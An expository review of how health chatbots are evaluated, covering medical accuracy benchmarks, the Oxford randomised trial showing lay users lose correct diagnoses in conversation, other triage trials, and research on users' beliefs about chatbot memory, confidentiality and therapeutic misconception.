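# Testing health chatbots for their effects on users' beliefs, trust and dependence

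## Health chatbots and how they are usually tested

A health chatbot is any conversational AI that people consult about their health, whether a general assistant such as ChatGPT or a product built for medicine or therapy. Developers usually judge these systems by how often their medical answers are right. Researchers in a smaller field study how the chatbots affect users: what users think the chatbot is, how much they trust and follow it, and whether they come to depend on it.

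General assistants probably account for most use of chatbots for health. According to OpenAI's *Improving health intelligence in ChatGPT* (2026), more than 230 million people ask ChatGPT about health or wellness each week. Several companies also offer consumer health products, such as OpenAI's ChatGPT Health, which users can connect to their medical records. Therapy chatbots, such as the long-running Wysa, offer conversation and exercises meant to relieve depression or anxiety. Clinics also have their own systems, such as ChatGPT for Clinicians, which OpenAI launched in April 2026. It supports doctors in their daily work, so the user who may trust it too much is a professional.

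These kinds overlap. Many people use a general assistant as a therapist, and others get AI health advice without opening a chatbot, because search engines now put an AI summary above their results.

Use of AI for health information has grown quickly. When KFF (2026), an American health policy organisation, polled 2,480 US adults in May 2026, 29% said they used AI tools or chatbots for health information at least monthly, up from 17% in June 2024. Surveys with other questions give similar shares. In a poll from February and March, KFF (2026) found that 32% had used AI for health advice in the past year, 29% for their physical health and 16% for their mental health. *From Diagnoses to Treatments, Why Americans Use AI Chatbots for Health* (Kikuchi, Pasquini and Yam, 2026) reports a Pew Research Center survey of 3,488 adults in June, in which 34% said they ever use a chatbot for at least one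 of eight health purposes. A quarter of all adults use one to work out what is causing their symptoms, and 15% to help decide whether to go to a doctor.

That 15% matters most for safety because a bad answer there can keep a sick person at home. Some users have no doctor to catch the mistake. Among people under 30 who use AI for health information, 38% told KFF that a major reason was having no regular provider or being unable to get an appointment.

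### Exam questions, graded conversations and triage cases

An accuracy benchmark is a fixed set of medical questions or cases used to score a model's answers, with no user involved. MedQA, which dates from 2020, takes its questions from the US medical licensing exam. In one question, a 27-year-old woman has chronic bronchitis and a genetic disease that affects a chloride transporter, and the model must choose which complication a vitamin deficiency might cause: blood vessels growing into the cornea, confusion with eye-muscle and balance problems, a deficiency that raw eggs make worse, or slow blood clotting. The model gets the point for choosing slow clotting, because the disease is cystic fibrosis, which hinders the absorption of vitamin K, and a lack of vitamin K slows clotting.

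The best models now answer nearly every question on this test correctly. On the leaderboard in Vals AI's *MedQA* (2026), OpenAI's o1 ranked first on 16 April 2026 with 96.52%, just ahead of GPT 5.1 with 96.38%. The much older GPT 3.5 scored 58.47%. Vals AI, a company that tests models, no longer runs MedQA on new releases. Even multiple-choice tests can mark correct answers as wrong. In *Medmarks*, a suite of 30 medical benchmarks, Warner, Grandhi and colleagues (2026) found that some models chose the right option but lost the point because they ignored the required answer format.

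HealthBench, which OpenAI released in 2025, is closer to ordinary use than multiple-choice tests are, since people rarely give a chatbot four options to choose from. It has thousands of health conversations, which Warner and colleagues describe as mostly patient-facing. Physicians wrote a rubric for each conversation, a set of criteria for marking the answer that are each worth between −10 and +10 points. *On Predicting the Post-training Potential of Pre-trained LLMs* (2026) reproduces an item in which a 39-year-old emergency physician reports that cardiac arrests in her hospital unit have risen to about 15 a month. The rubric for this item has ten criteria, and an answer scores lower if, for example, it wrongly claims that the drug vasopressin should replace epinephrine.

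A language model does the marking. It receives the conversation and one criterion at a time, and returns true or false. *Safety-Preserving Medical LLM Fine-Tuning via Bilevel Data Selection* (2026) sets out the arithmetic:

score for one conversation = points for all criteria met, negative ones included ÷ total positive points available

Suppose a rubric offers 40 positive points. An answer that earns 28 of them but loses 8 for an error scores 20 out of 40, or 50%. The overall score is the average across conversations, all weighted equally, and a negative average counts as zero. A HealthBench score of 60% is therefore closer to a mark for completeness, with deductions for mistakes, than to the percentage of answers that are right.

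*Does the Citation Matter?* (2026) applied the rubrics to 3,474 of the AI Overviews that Google shows above its search results, with a median of 12 criteria per answer. OpenAI now reports scores on HealthBench Professional, a harder version for clinicians' chats. In about a third of its examples, physicians were trying to find the models' weaknesses, according to *OpenAI claims new ChatGPT model outperforms physicians on clinical tasks* (Becker's Physician Leadership). OpenAI's launch page from September 2026, *GPT-6 Astra*, lists scores of 63.4% for that model, 60.5% for GPT-5.6 Sol, 58.1% for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 and 52.1% for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash. Gaps of a few points deserve little weight, because OpenAI wrote the benchmark and ran the Claude models on it itself.

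In a triage test, a participant or a model reads vignettes, which are written medical cases to be treated as real, and chooses a disposition for each: what care the patient should seek, from staying at home to calling an ambulance. Researchers used this method on online symptom checkers long before the current chatbots, and they still dispute what it has shown about ChatGPT Health.

Most vignettes present the whole case at once. *CARE-BENCH* (Hua, Na and Ayubcha, 2026) instead reveals each of its 500 cases in up to three stages and scores the action a model recommends at each stage. In one case, a woman writes that she had severe abdominal pain a couple of weeks ago and still has pain in her back and stomach. In her next message, she adds that a clinic found blood in her urine and that she feels close to fainting every time she stands up, so she now needs urgent care the same day.

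The scores are much lower than those on MedQA. Given only the patient's words, 11 models chose the right action in 32.7% to 52.0% of the stages that Hua and colleagues held back for testing. A short instruction to be brief, safe and action-oriented raised the range to 46.1% to 63.9%. GPT-5.5 rose from 47.6% to 56.1% and Claude Opus 4.7 from 49.8% to 62.1%. Overall accuracy also doesn't show whether a model tends to recommend too much care or too little. With the instruction, GPT-5.5 missed only 9.8% of the urgent cases, but it recommended professional care in 56.9% of the stages that did not call for it.

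The models did worst when they should have asked for more information. They asked in 19.0% of these cases, or 33.5% with the instruction. When Hua and colleagues typed "I feel dizzy. What should I do?" into ChatGPT-5.5 on 20 May 2026, the reply began with advice to sit or lie down, followed by a long list of reasons to call 911, with questions only at the end. They argue that a dizzy reader would struggle to find the next step in this reply. This is plausible but untested, because no patients took part in the study.

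### What the scores leave out

A benchmark score describes only the text that a model produced. It does not show whether a user who asked about dizziness understood the reply, took its list of emergencies as a real warning or as legal boilerplate, or felt calmer or more frightened afterwards. It also does not show what the user did next. Good answers do not guarantee good decisions. In a trial at Oxford, people who consulted a chatbot made worse choices than the same models did when researchers gave the models the case directly.

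People who design evaluations know about the gap. *Standardizing and Scaffolding Health Care AI-Chatbot Evaluation* (2025) merges 11 evaluation frameworks into a list of 271 questions, with a separate heading for automation bias, the tendency to accept automated suggestions without questioning them. Evaluators who use the list would still have to measure that bias.

Of the people who had used AI for physical health, 69% told KFF that they trusted it a great deal or a fair amount to provide reliable health information, and 58% said they had later followed up with a doctor or other provider. In the May poll, 56% of all adults felt confident that they could tell true from false in a chatbot's health information. Nobody checked the answers these people had received, so the figures cannot show whether their trust or confidence was justified.

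The terms for these effects are easy to confuse, so a single example helps. A 58-year-old man wakes with pressure in his chest and describes it to a chatbot, which replies that he has probably strained a muscle and should rest.

His beliefs here are those about the chatbot itself, such as that it can read his heart rate from his watch or that a nurse looks over the conversation. These beliefs may be wrong. Trust is his attitude to the chatbot or its answer, and he trusts the answer if he judges that it deserves belief. Reliance is acting on the answer, for example by going back to bed because of it.

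Trust and reliance often go together, but a user can have one without the other. He may find the chatbot's answer convincing but go to hospital anyway because his wife insists. Or he may doubt the answer but act on it because he cannot afford the emergency department. In KFF's spring poll, 19% of AI health users said the cost of seeing a provider was a major reason they asked AI. Dependence takes longer to appear. Months later, he may ask the chatbot about every twinge and no longer check anything for himself, or become anxious when he cannot reach it.

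If the pain was a heart attack, going back to bed was over-reliance, which means acting on a wrong answer. If it was muscle pain, he was right to rest, though perhaps only by luck. Researchers cannot tell from one answer whether he trusts the chatbot too much. They need many answers, some right and some wrong, to measure calibration, which is how closely his trust or reliance matches how often the chatbot is right.

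### Terms from the research

Researchers measure these effects with user studies, in which people use or judge a chatbot and the researchers record what they believe, feel or do. In KFF's spring poll, only 18% of people who had not used AI for physical health trusted it for health information, compared with 69% of those who had. Using AI may build trust, or people who already trust it may be more likely to try it. Researchers can separate these explanations by randomly assigning people to use either the chatbot or an alternative, such as a search engine. The groups then differ at the start only by chance, so a later difference too large to be explained by chance comes from the tool.

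Researchers preregister a study by publishing their hypotheses, sample size and planned analysis before they see the data. This guards against selectively reporting the outcomes that happened to show an effect. If researchers measure 20 independent outcomes and accept a 5% risk of a false positive on each, they have a 64% chance of at least one false positive even if the chatbot has no effect.

Most studies measure attitudes with agreement scales. Participants rate statements such as "I trust this answer" from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree), and the researchers usually average the ratings for several such statements. Summaries of graded answers need care. When Kikuchi and colleagues asked chatbot health users how helpful the information was, 47% called it extremely or very helpful and another 48% called it somewhat helpful. A headline could accurately say that either 47% or 95%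 found it helpful, depending on whether "somewhat helpful" is counted.

An effect size expresses the difference between groups on a common scale. Cohen's d is the difference between two group averages divided by the standard deviation, which measures how widely individual scores spread within the groups. If people who saw a warning rate their trust at 3.5 on average, people who saw none rate it at 3.9, and the standard deviation is 0.8, then d is 0.4 ÷ 0.8, or 0.5. By convention, 0.2 is small, 0.5 is medium and 0.8 is large. The groups still overlap heavily at 0.5. If the scores follow a bell curve, about 31% of the people who saw no warning would trust the chatbot less than the average person who saw one.

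A confidence interval shows how precise an estimate is. If researchers repeated a study many times and computed a 95% interval each time, about 95% of those intervals would contain the true value. Hua and colleagues compared each model's accuracy on the last stage of a case, when all the facts are available, with its accuracy over all stages. Without the extra instruction, Claude Haiku 4.5 did 28.9 points better on the last stage (interval 20.2 to 37.5), so the gain is hard to doubt. Mistral Large 3 did 6.9 points better, but its interval (−0.9 to 14.3) includes zero, so the true gain may be nil. Confidence intervals account only for chance variation, not for errors caused by badly worded questions or respondents who misremember.

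Validity, which means that a scale measures what its name claims, is the hardest of these requirements to meet. The problem also affects accuracy benchmarks. Hua and colleagues used GPT-5.5 to decide which action each reply recommended, then had two people check 120 of its decisions. One reviewer agreed with 95.0% of them and the other with 85.0%, so even the meaning of a reply is partly a matter of judgement. Inner states are even harder to measure. A questionnaire on dependence might include the statement "I use the chatbot every day for my health". Someone who feels lost without the chatbot would agree, but so would a person with diabetes who uses it to count carbohydrates at breakfast.

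## What users decide compared with what the model knows

The Oxford trial can be used to compare what a large language model (LLM) answers by itself, what it writes to a lay user, and what the user then decides on the same medical cases. Bean, Payne and colleagues published it in *Nature Medicine* in February 2026 as *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*. They recruited 1,298 adults in the UK and collected the data between 21 August and 14 October 2024. The LLMs behind the chatbots were OpenAI's GPT-4o, Meta's Llama 3 and Cohere's Command R+.

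Three doctors wrote ten vignettes about common conditions and revised them until they agreed on the best disposition for each. The cases range from a cold to a subarachnoid haemorrhage, a bleed around the brain that can kill. Four other doctors, who did not know the intended answers, then listed the conditions that could plausibly explain each case. The vignettes also contain a lot of irrelevant detail, which participants have to separate from the important symptoms. In one, the participant plays a 20-year-old electrical engineering student who gets a severe headache at the cinema on a Friday night, and has to recognise that its sudden onset is important.

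For each vignette, participants chose which healthcare service they needed from five options: self-care, a routine GP appointment, urgent primary care, the emergency department or an ambulance. They were also asked to name all the medical conditions they considered relevant, and the researchers marked this answer as right if at least one condition was on the doctors' list.

The researchers randomly assigned participants to one of the three models or to a control group, who could use whatever they normally would at home. Most of the control group used a search engine or went straight to a trusted website, usually the website of the NHS, Britain's public health service. Most participants worked through two vignettes, which gave 600 answers per group.

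### How the right answer gets lost

The researchers also gave each model the full text of the vignettes and asked it the same two questions. On average, the models named a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases. When participants described the cases in their own words, the models mentioned a relevant condition much less often, and many participants who saw one left it out of their final answer.

| | GPT-4o | Llama 3 | Command R+ |
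|---|---|---|---|
| Model alone named a relevant condition | 94.7% | 99.2% | 90.8% |
| Model mentioned one in conversation with a participant | 65.7% | 67.0% | 73.2% |
| Participant named one in the final answer | below 34.5% | below 34.5% | below 34.5% |

The ranking of the models changes from step to step. Llama 3 did best when tested alone and Command R+ did worst, but Command R+ mentioned a relevant condition most often in conversations with real users. Its users then named the fewest relevant conditions. Some of these differences are within the margin of error, so they don't show that Command R+ is better at conversation. Still, the scores from testing the models alone would have been little help to someone choosing among the three.

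Participants were only slightly better than chance at picking correct conditions from the chatbot's suggestions. The models mentioned an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, of which 34.0% were correct. Participants named an average of 1.33, of which 38.7% were correct.

In Bean and colleagues' study, the control group was more likely than the chatbot users to name a relevant condition. Its odds of doing so were 1.76 times as high (95% interval 1.45 to 2.13). Odds are the chance that an event happens divided by the chance that it does not. If a third of the chatbot users named a relevant condition, their odds would be 0.5. The control group's odds would be 1.76 × 0.5 = 0.88, so about 47% of its members (0.88 ÷ 1.88) would have named one. For the most serious conditions on the doctors' lists, the control group's odds were 1.57 times as high as the chatbot users' (1.28 to 1.92).

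The fall from 95% to about a third probably overstates the loss somewhat. One match was enough for success, so longer lists had a better chance, and a model asked for all relevant conditions may well list more than the average of 1.33 that participants listed. This matters less for the comparison with the control group, because people in both groups answered the same question.

### What the transcripts contain

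The researchers closely read 30 conversations, one for each combination of model and vignette, to find out where information was lost. In 16 of them, the user's first message gave only part of the information that the model needed. The user mentioned further symptoms later in only seven of those 16. One participant with the gallstones vignette never told Command R+ where the pain was, how bad it was or how often it came, all of which a doctor would have asked about.

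The models also made mistakes that were not caused by missing facts. In two conversations, the model's first reply was right, but it added wrong suggestions after the user gave more detail. In two others, the model focused on a single phrase that was not central to the case, such as "Saudi Arabia". One reply to a participant in Britain recommended an incomplete American phone number and Triple Zero, the Australian emergency line.

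In the most alarming example, two people given the haemorrhage vignette told GPT-4o about a terrible headache, a stiff neck and sensitivity to light. One added that the headache had come on suddenly, and GPT-4o correctly sent that user to emergency care. It advised the other to lie down in a dark room. Sudden onset is the classic sign of a haemorrhage, so the model was right to give it weight. But the other symptoms also fit meningitis, which is an emergency too, and the second user had described them reasonably well.

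Several users asked mainly closed questions, such as whether stress could be the cause, which narrowed what the model discussed. One explained a choice by saying that "the AI seemed pretty confident". Another withheld a fact to test the chatbot's suggestions against it later. In a conversation about renal colic, the pain of a kidney stone, Llama 3 misinterpreted the symptoms at first and the user guided it to the right answer. Thirty conversations are too few to estimate how common these patterns are, but they suggest that neither the models nor the users were solely to blame.

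### The choice of care

The disposition is a more important outcome than the name of the illness, because a wrong name does little harm if the patient still goes to the right place. The models were much weaker at choosing the disposition than at naming the illness. Given the full vignette, GPT-4o chose the doctors' disposition in 64.7% of cases, Command R+ in 55.5% and Llama 3 in 48.8%, an average of 56.3%. Participants chose it in 43.0% of cases overall. No chatbot group exceeded 44.2%, and none differed significantly from the control group.

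Guessing among five options would give 20%, so participants did better than chance, but most of their answers were still wrong. When they were wrong, they more often chose too little care than too much, with or without a chatbot. GPT-4o users rated their cases as slightly more urgent than the control group did, but the difference was not significant. This gives little support to the worry that cautious chatbots will send large numbers of healthy people to hospital, at least for these models.

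The gap between model and user is about 13 points here, compared with about 60 for naming conditions, and much of the problem comes from the models' own advice. Someone who copied Llama 3's choice every time would have been wrong in about half of the cases. The difference between Llama 3 alone and the people who used it was small enough that it could have been due to chance.

The trial found no significant difference from the control group, but chatbots could still be modestly better or worse than search engines. With 600 answers per group, chance alone can shift the difference between two groups by five or six percentage points in either direction.

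GPT-4o users named fewer relevant conditions than the control group and were no better at choosing care. Yet after the task, they were more likely than the control group to recommend language models to friends or family for medical purposes.

### Two cheaper tests

A trial with 1,298 people is slow and expensive. Bean and colleagues checked whether either of two cheaper tests would give the same information. They added both after preregistering the trial, so these results are more exploratory than the main ones.

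One comparison used MedQA, a set of licensing-exam questions. The researchers selected 236 questions that mentioned the conditions in the study's vignettes, scored each model on them, and compared the scores with those of participants who had used the same model on the matching vignette. Across the 30 pairs of model and vignette, the exam score was higher than the participants' score in all 30 for naming conditions and in 26 for dispositions. This gap is unsurprising because the tasks differ in difficulty. The more damaging result is that the two scores were largely uncorrelated, so a model's strength on exam questions about a condition did not indicate how well its users would handle a case of it. In several pairs, the exam score was above 80% and the user score was below 20%.

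The matching was rough, however, because only six of the questions were on tinnitus and ten on subarachnoid haemorrhage. With six questions, a single answer changes the score by 17 percentage points, and noise of that size would hide a moderate correlation.

The other candidate was a simulated patient. The researchers told GPT-4o to play a patient with no medical knowledge, gave it a vignette and had it consult one of the three models before answering the same two questions. They ran ten conversations for each pair of vignette and model, 300 in all. The simulated patients chose the right disposition in 57.3% of cases and named a relevant condition in 60.7%, both well above the rates for real participants.

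The simulated patients were also much more uniform than people. In 26 of the 30 pairs, all ten chose the right disposition or all ten chose a wrong one. Their scores also poorly predicted which cases real people would find difficult. The researchers fitted a line predicting real participants' scores on each vignette from the simulated patients' scores. A slope of 1 would mean that a case ten points easier for simulated patients was also ten points easier for real ones, and a slope of 0 would mean no relation. For dispositions, the slopes were 0.33 ± 0.25 with GPT-4o, 0.31 ± 0.31 with Llama 3 and 0.20 ± 0.38 with Command R+. For naming conditions, they were −0.01, −0.17 and −0.01, all indistinguishable from zero.

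Ten vignettes per model is a small sample for fitting a line, and a simulated patient might do better if it were built on a newer model or told to forget things and ramble. But a developer who relied on this version in 2024 would have overestimated the results by 14 points for dispositions and by more than 26 for conditions.

### From a high score to safe use

The argument that a chatbot is safe for the public because it scores well on medical benchmarks has several premises, and its proponents rarely state them all. A full version might be as follows.

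1. The model answers medical exam questions correctly.
2. A model that does so also gives the right advice on an everyday case when it has all the facts.
3. In conversation with a lay user, the model gets the facts it needs.
4. The user recognises the right advice and follows it.
5. Advice of this quality leads to decisions at least as good as those people make with their usual sources.

Conclusion: the public can safely use the model.

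The trial does not challenge the claim about exam questions, since the models mostly passed. The claim about everyday cases holds for naming conditions but is doubtful for dispositions, where the models were wrong 43.7% of the time even when given every fact. The trial mainly undermines the premises about conversation. Users often did not supply the facts, the models often did not obtain them, and users who were shown a correct suggestion often left it out of their answer.

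Bean and colleagues found that people using chatbots were worse at naming conditions than people using their usual sources, but found neither benefit nor harm from chatbots in the choice of care. Their plain-language summary says that people "are better off using online searches or their own judgment", which is true only of naming conditions. The result on choice of care removes a reason for thinking chatbots safe, but doesn't show that they are more dangerous than a search engine.

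Raman, Cortes-Gomez and colleagues (2026), in *Healthcare LLM Benchmarks Are Only as Good as Their Explicit Assumptions*, used the Oxford data to estimate how much each hidden assumption matters. They treat the gap between benchmark and real use as a sum, with one term for each assumption that fails:

performance in use − performance on the benchmark = sum of the changes due to each failed assumption

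The models scored 95% when given the doctors' full text. The figure fell 12 points, to 83%, when a single message written by a participant replaced that text, and another 19 points, to 64%, when whole conversations replaced the single messages. It fell a further 30 points, to 34%, in a final step that the researchers attribute to the users' own decisions.

The large loss from conversation is surprising, because further messages should add facts. Perhaps users who chat ask narrower questions, like the one about stress, and get narrower answers. The split of the 31 points into 12 and 19 depends on the order in which Raman and colleagues relax the assumptions, though the total does not. The last 30 points are the remainder, so they also include any effect of the participants' short lists. Raman and colleagues present the figures as an illustration from one trial and do not expect them to hold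 elsewhere.

The division is still useful in practice. A benchmark that included messages written by patients and conversations of several turns could account for roughly half of the gap. No benchmark can account for the rest, which depends on what people do after reading the answer. Raman and colleagues therefore propose evaluating chatbots in stages, starting with benchmarks and moving on to real conversations, then behavioural studies and trials. They also want each benchmark to have a card listing its assumptions, such as who wrote the cases and whether the test treats the model's output as the final decision. They have not tested whether such cards would change anyone's behaviour.

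### Old models, invented cases and paid participants

The Oxford result may be out of date because the models are old. In the October 2026 results listed in *The Value of System 1 Models in Medicine* (2026), GPT-6 Luna Decisions answered 98% of MedQA questions correctly. Bean and colleagues accept that newer or specialised models will probably score higher on benchmarks, and they call their result a lower bound on performance. But they say it is unclear whether users would benefit or whether the gap between model and user would only grow.

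The 2024 models already named a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases when they had the full facts, so more medical knowledge could add at most about five points to that figure. Any large improvement in users' results on this measure has to come from better conversation, in which the model asks for missing information and gives an answer that the user can act on. Newer models may well be better at this, but those that Hua and colleagues tested in 2026 usually failed to ask for missing information. The models alone were far from perfect at recommending dispositions, however, so better advice there could help users even if they get no better at following it.

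A second objection is that the cases were invented. Participants felt no pain or fear, and they could not check for a symptom that the vignette left out. Bean and colleagues used vignettes to limit the risk to participants and to give every group comparable cases. They acknowledge that this leaves out the urgency and stress of real illness, and recommend more realistic tests once models succeed on written scenarios. It is hard to say in which direction this biases the results. Real patients know where it hurts and have good reason to mention it, but they may leave out more when frightened, and they have no written description of their symptoms to copy from.

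Research with real patients has begun but cannot yet settle the question. According to Live Well News' *Google's AI chatbot took medical histories from 98 real patients* (2026), no conversation met the preset criteria for a safety stop, but the supervising physicians at the one hospital involved corrected or supplemented up to six of them. The study had no comparison group, so it cannot show whether the chatbot did better or worse than usual history-taking.

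Payment is the weakest of the three objections. The researchers paid each participant £2.25, and people who do online studies for money may hurry. Bean and colleagues do not discuss this directly, but the control group received the same pay and still did better at naming conditions. Carelessness could explain the difference only if it hurt chatbot users more. That is possible, since describing a case to a chatbot may take more effort than typing two words into a search engine. The researchers also replaced 98 participants whose model had failed to respond, which may have favoured the chatbots, since real users sometimes face this problem too.

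The trial's control group may have been harder to outperform than one in a country without a service like the NHS website, which is free, well known and written for the public. AI summaries in search results were still rare when the trial took place, but a control group today would often read one without asking for it.

### Other trials with lay users

In *Technology-supported self-triage decision making*, Kopka, Wang and colleagues report a German trial from March 2024 that tested 600 people with 27 vignettes, based on descriptions real patients had written while deciding whether to seek care. Each participant chose between emergency care, a doctor's appointment and self-care, then saw advice from either ChatGPT or Ada, a symptom checker that asks structured questions, and chose again. The researchers had entered the cases themselves, so the advice did not depend on how completely participants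 described them. This removed one of the steps at which Oxford's participants lost information.

ChatGPT still did not help its users, who chose correctly in 54.8% of cases before the advice and 54.2% after it. Ada's users improved from 53.2% to 64.5%. Most of that gain came from cases in which self-care was enough. Ada's users recognised 13.1% of these before the advice and 36.9% after it, while ChatGPT's users fell from 16.3% to 8.1%. ChatGPT's users did get better at recognising emergencies, rising from 68.2% to 90.9%, but there were too few such cases for the rise to be statistically significant.

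Kopka and colleagues also interviewed 24 people who used one of the two tools. Some of those who found the advice overwhelming, or far from what they had expected, responded by choosing more urgent care. One had been fairly sure that the symptoms were not urgent until ChatGPT listed the worst possibilities first. These accounts are consistent with the fall in self-care choices but not with the Oxford trial, where chatbot users tended to choose too little care. However, the two trials used different cases and scales.

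The trials agree on the main point that a general chatbot from 2024 did not improve lay people's choice of care. Kopka and colleagues also report that another kind of tool did, so users ignoring advice can't fully explain the result. Part of the explanation may be that general models were not much better than lay people at this task. The systematic review *Accuracy of online symptom assessment applications, large language models, and laypeople* found that language models chose the right level of care in 58% to 76% of cases across studies and lay people in 47% to 62%. Because these ranges are so close, even users who always followed a model's advice would sometimes gain very little.

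*The Diagnostic and Triage Capacity of Laypeople-large Language Model Collaboration in China* (NCT07250516), a much larger trial by Huazhong University of Science and Technology, could test this with later models. Each of its 6,360 adult participants read one of 48 vignettes, listed up to three possible causes in order of likelihood and chose how soon to seek care. They then consulted either DeepSeek (v3 or r1) or a search engine and answered again. The university also gave the vignettes to 33 physicians and to four models working alone, so it can compare users, doctors and models on the same cases. Data collection ran from 27 April to 1 July 2025, but the university appears not to have published results by early December 2026.

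The registered plan excludes people who finished in under 180 seconds in the search group but under 360 seconds in the DeepSeek group. It also excludes people who answered "don't know". If the stricter time limit removes more careless participants from the DeepSeek group, that group's results, when they appear, will look better than they should.

Two studies of people with real symptoms are more favourable to AI, but neither directly contradicts the Oxford study. Xi (2026), in a summary for the site 2 Minute Medicine, reports that Cotte and colleagues examined patients' intentions and actual care after they used an AI symptom-assessment platform. Patients became less uncertain and used healthcare more appropriately. However, a change after using a tool is weaker evidence than a difference between randomised groups, and a dedicated assessment platform may be more like Ada than a general chatbot.

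The other study is much larger and is randomised, but it measures something else. *SymptomAI* (Breda, Yousif and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment at Google in which 13,917 people discussed their own symptoms with one of five chatbots in the Fitbit app between June 2025 and April 2026. All five ran on Gemini 2.0 Flash. One let the user lead the conversation, as most consumer chatbots do. The other four drew out more information by asking either a doctor's standard questions or questions the model chose.

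The researchers checked whether the diagnosis that a participant later reported from a healthcare provider was among the chatbot's top five diagnoses. The four chatbots that sought more information were on average 27.6% more accurate than the one that let users lead. Fixed medical questions gave slightly higher accuracy than free ones (77.5% against 72.1%), though this difference could be due to chance. An older model can therefore get much of the information that users leave out if it is instructed to interview them. People may also welcome the questions. In *Towards Better Health Conversations* (2025), 8 of 10 participants preferred a prototype that asked questions for four turns before answering.

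Breda and colleagues did not measure whether participants believed the diagnosis or sought the right care because of it. Their result addresses the problem of users leaving out facts, but not the 30 points that Raman and colleagues trace to users' decisions. There still appears to be no published randomised trial of how a model from 2025 or 2026 affects lay people's choice of care.

*Improving AI-Assisted Medical Diagnosis and Triage by the General Public*, a trial by Lahore University of Management Sciences in Pakistan, tests a chat interface designed to reduce both losses. It began on 25 July 2026, with a planned enrolment of 220 people. The interface instructs GPT-4o to ask clarifying questions before it suggests anything, and presents the final answer in a fixed layout with the possible conditions, the approximate likelihood of each and one recommended level of care. The comparison group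 uses ordinary GPT-4o, and both groups may also search the web with AI summaries switched off. The trial can therefore show whether the new interface works better than ordinary chat, but not whether either works better than a search engine alone.

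## What users believe the chatbot is and can do

People who ask a chatbot about their health also have beliefs about what is answering them. A man with chest pressure might go back to bed because he thinks a nurse is reading the conversation and would step in if he were in danger. If no nurse is reading it, he has based his decision on a false belief, even if the medical answer was right.

Belief accuracy is how correct a user's beliefs are about what the chatbot is and what it can and cannot do. It is easier to test with separate questions, because a user can be right about one and wrong about another.

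| Subject of the belief | A question for the user | What settles the right answer |
|---|---|---|
| Its nature | Does a person or a computer program write the replies? | How the company runs the service |
| Supervision | Will a doctor or nurse read this conversation? | Whether anyone has that job |
| Assessment | Can it tell whether your pulse is irregular? | The devices and records it has access to |
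| Errors | Of ten answers to questions like yours, how many will be right? | Tests on similar questions |
| Memory | Could what you write today affect its replies in a new chat next week? | The memory function and its settings |
| Confidentiality | Does the privacy law that binds your doctor also bind this company? | National law and the terms of service |
| Emergencies | If you describe an emergency, will the service alert anyone? | The product's procedures |

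The right answers differ between products, so a tester has to write an answer key for each one. The answers also change over time. In interviews for *Understanding Users' Privacy Perceptions Towards LLM's RAG-based Memory* (2025), some users thought a chatbot's memory lasted only as long as the chat window, and some of them opened a new chat when they wanted a fresh start. Their belief fits early chatbots, which kept nothing between sessions, but many current chatbots keep information from one session to the next.

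Zaman and Hoque (2026), in *Vulnerabilities in Personalization*, examined ChatGPT histories donated in February 2026 by 1,057 people in India, Nigeria, Brazil and Pakistan. About 21% of the conversations contained personal health information. ChatGPT had also saved notes about these users for later chats, and in over 95% of cases the user's preceding message had not asked it to. The researchers searched that message for phrases such as "remember this", so they may have missed some indirect requests, but probably too few to change the overall result. They did not ask the donors what they thought ChatGPT kept, so the study can be used to check users' answers to a question about memory, but does not show how many would answer incorrectly.

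Confidentiality is one of the few subjects on which researchers have compared users' beliefs with the facts. In August and September 2024, Kwesi, Cao and colleagues (2025, *Exploring User Security and Privacy Attitudes and Concerns*) interviewed 21 US adults who used general assistants or companion chatbots for mental health support at least once a month. Seven believed that HIPAA (the US medical privacy law) or similar rules covered their chats. HIPAA applies only to certain healthcare organisations and their business partners, and most general chatbot services are neither. One participant reasoned that a chatbot with a database of research should also have access to the relevant laws. Another had signed confidentiality papers with human therapists and assumed that ChatGPT's terms of service contained the same promise.

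Seventeen of the 21 people interviewed had only a vague idea of how companies store or use their data, and 13 said they never read privacy policies. These interviews are good evidence of how people come to hold a false belief, but poor evidence of how many hold it. Even if the 21 had been a random sample of users, a result of seven out of 21 would be compatible with a true share from about 15% to 57%.

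### Therapeutic misconception

Research ethicists studied a similar misunderstanding long before therapy chatbots became common. In 1982, Paul Appelbaum and colleagues reported on interviews with psychiatric patients who had joined clinical trials. The trials assigned treatments at random, and some included a placebo. Yet *Clinical Trials and Medical Care* (Henderson, Churchill and colleagues, 2007) reports that many patients believed they had been given the medication that was best for them personally. Appelbaum's group called this the therapeutic misconception. It undermines consent, because patients who think a doctor chose their treatment cannot weigh what they give up by joining a trial.

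Later researchers disagreed about how much the term "therapeutic misconception" covers. Henderson and colleagues proposed a narrow definition, in which people have the misconception if they do not understand that the defining purpose of clinical research is to produce general knowledge. They left out excessive hopes of benefit, since a patient can understand the purpose and still be too optimistic. *Therapeutic misunderstandings in modern research* describes the ethicists Horng and Grady's separate term for this second error, therapeutic misestimation. It means misjudging the size of a risk or benefit, and its importance depends on the person. For example, a professional violinist who underestimates the risk of nerve damage in the fingertips has more to lose than most patients.

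In *Your robot therapist is not your therapist*, Khawaja and Bélisle-Pipon (2023) applied the older term "therapeutic misconception" to therapy chatbots. They use it for users who overestimate the support a chatbot can give and underestimate its limits, and this usage has since spread. Henderson and colleagues would not count this as a therapeutic misconception, because it concerns how much benefit to expect. Users who mistake a commercial product for a form of care and overlook the company's interest in their data would be a closer parallel to the trial patients. Khawaja and Bélisle-Pipon also mention this mistake, but as a consequence of misplaced trust.

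Researchers can use a true-or-false question to detect a user's mistake about the chatbot's purpose, but to detect an overestimate of its performance, they also need to know how well it performs.

Khawaja and Bélisle-Pipon's main example is a fictional patient called Jane, who has lost her job and lives far from her therapist. The therapist suggests a $10-a-month chatbot that will track Jane's mood, offer exercises from cognitive behavioural therapy, send weekly reports and alert the therapist to any major change. Jane improves for a while, but a new job makes her anxious and she tells the chatbot about suicidal thoughts. It offers exercises, reading and helpline numbers, and alerts the therapist, who phones her. Jane is disappointed that the chatbot could not give her the care she needed.

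This is an odd illustration, because the chatbot did everything the therapist had promised. If Jane expected the alert, she was right about supervision and emergencies and wrong only about the quality of care. A user of an unsupervised app who expects such an alert makes a far more dangerous mistake, but the same label applies to both.

### Four routes to the misconception

Khawaja and Bélisle-Pipon name four things that might lead users to expect too much of a chatbot: marketing, a bond users feel with it, poor design, and limits on users' autonomy. They collected no data from users, so the support for each depends on the examples and studies they cite.

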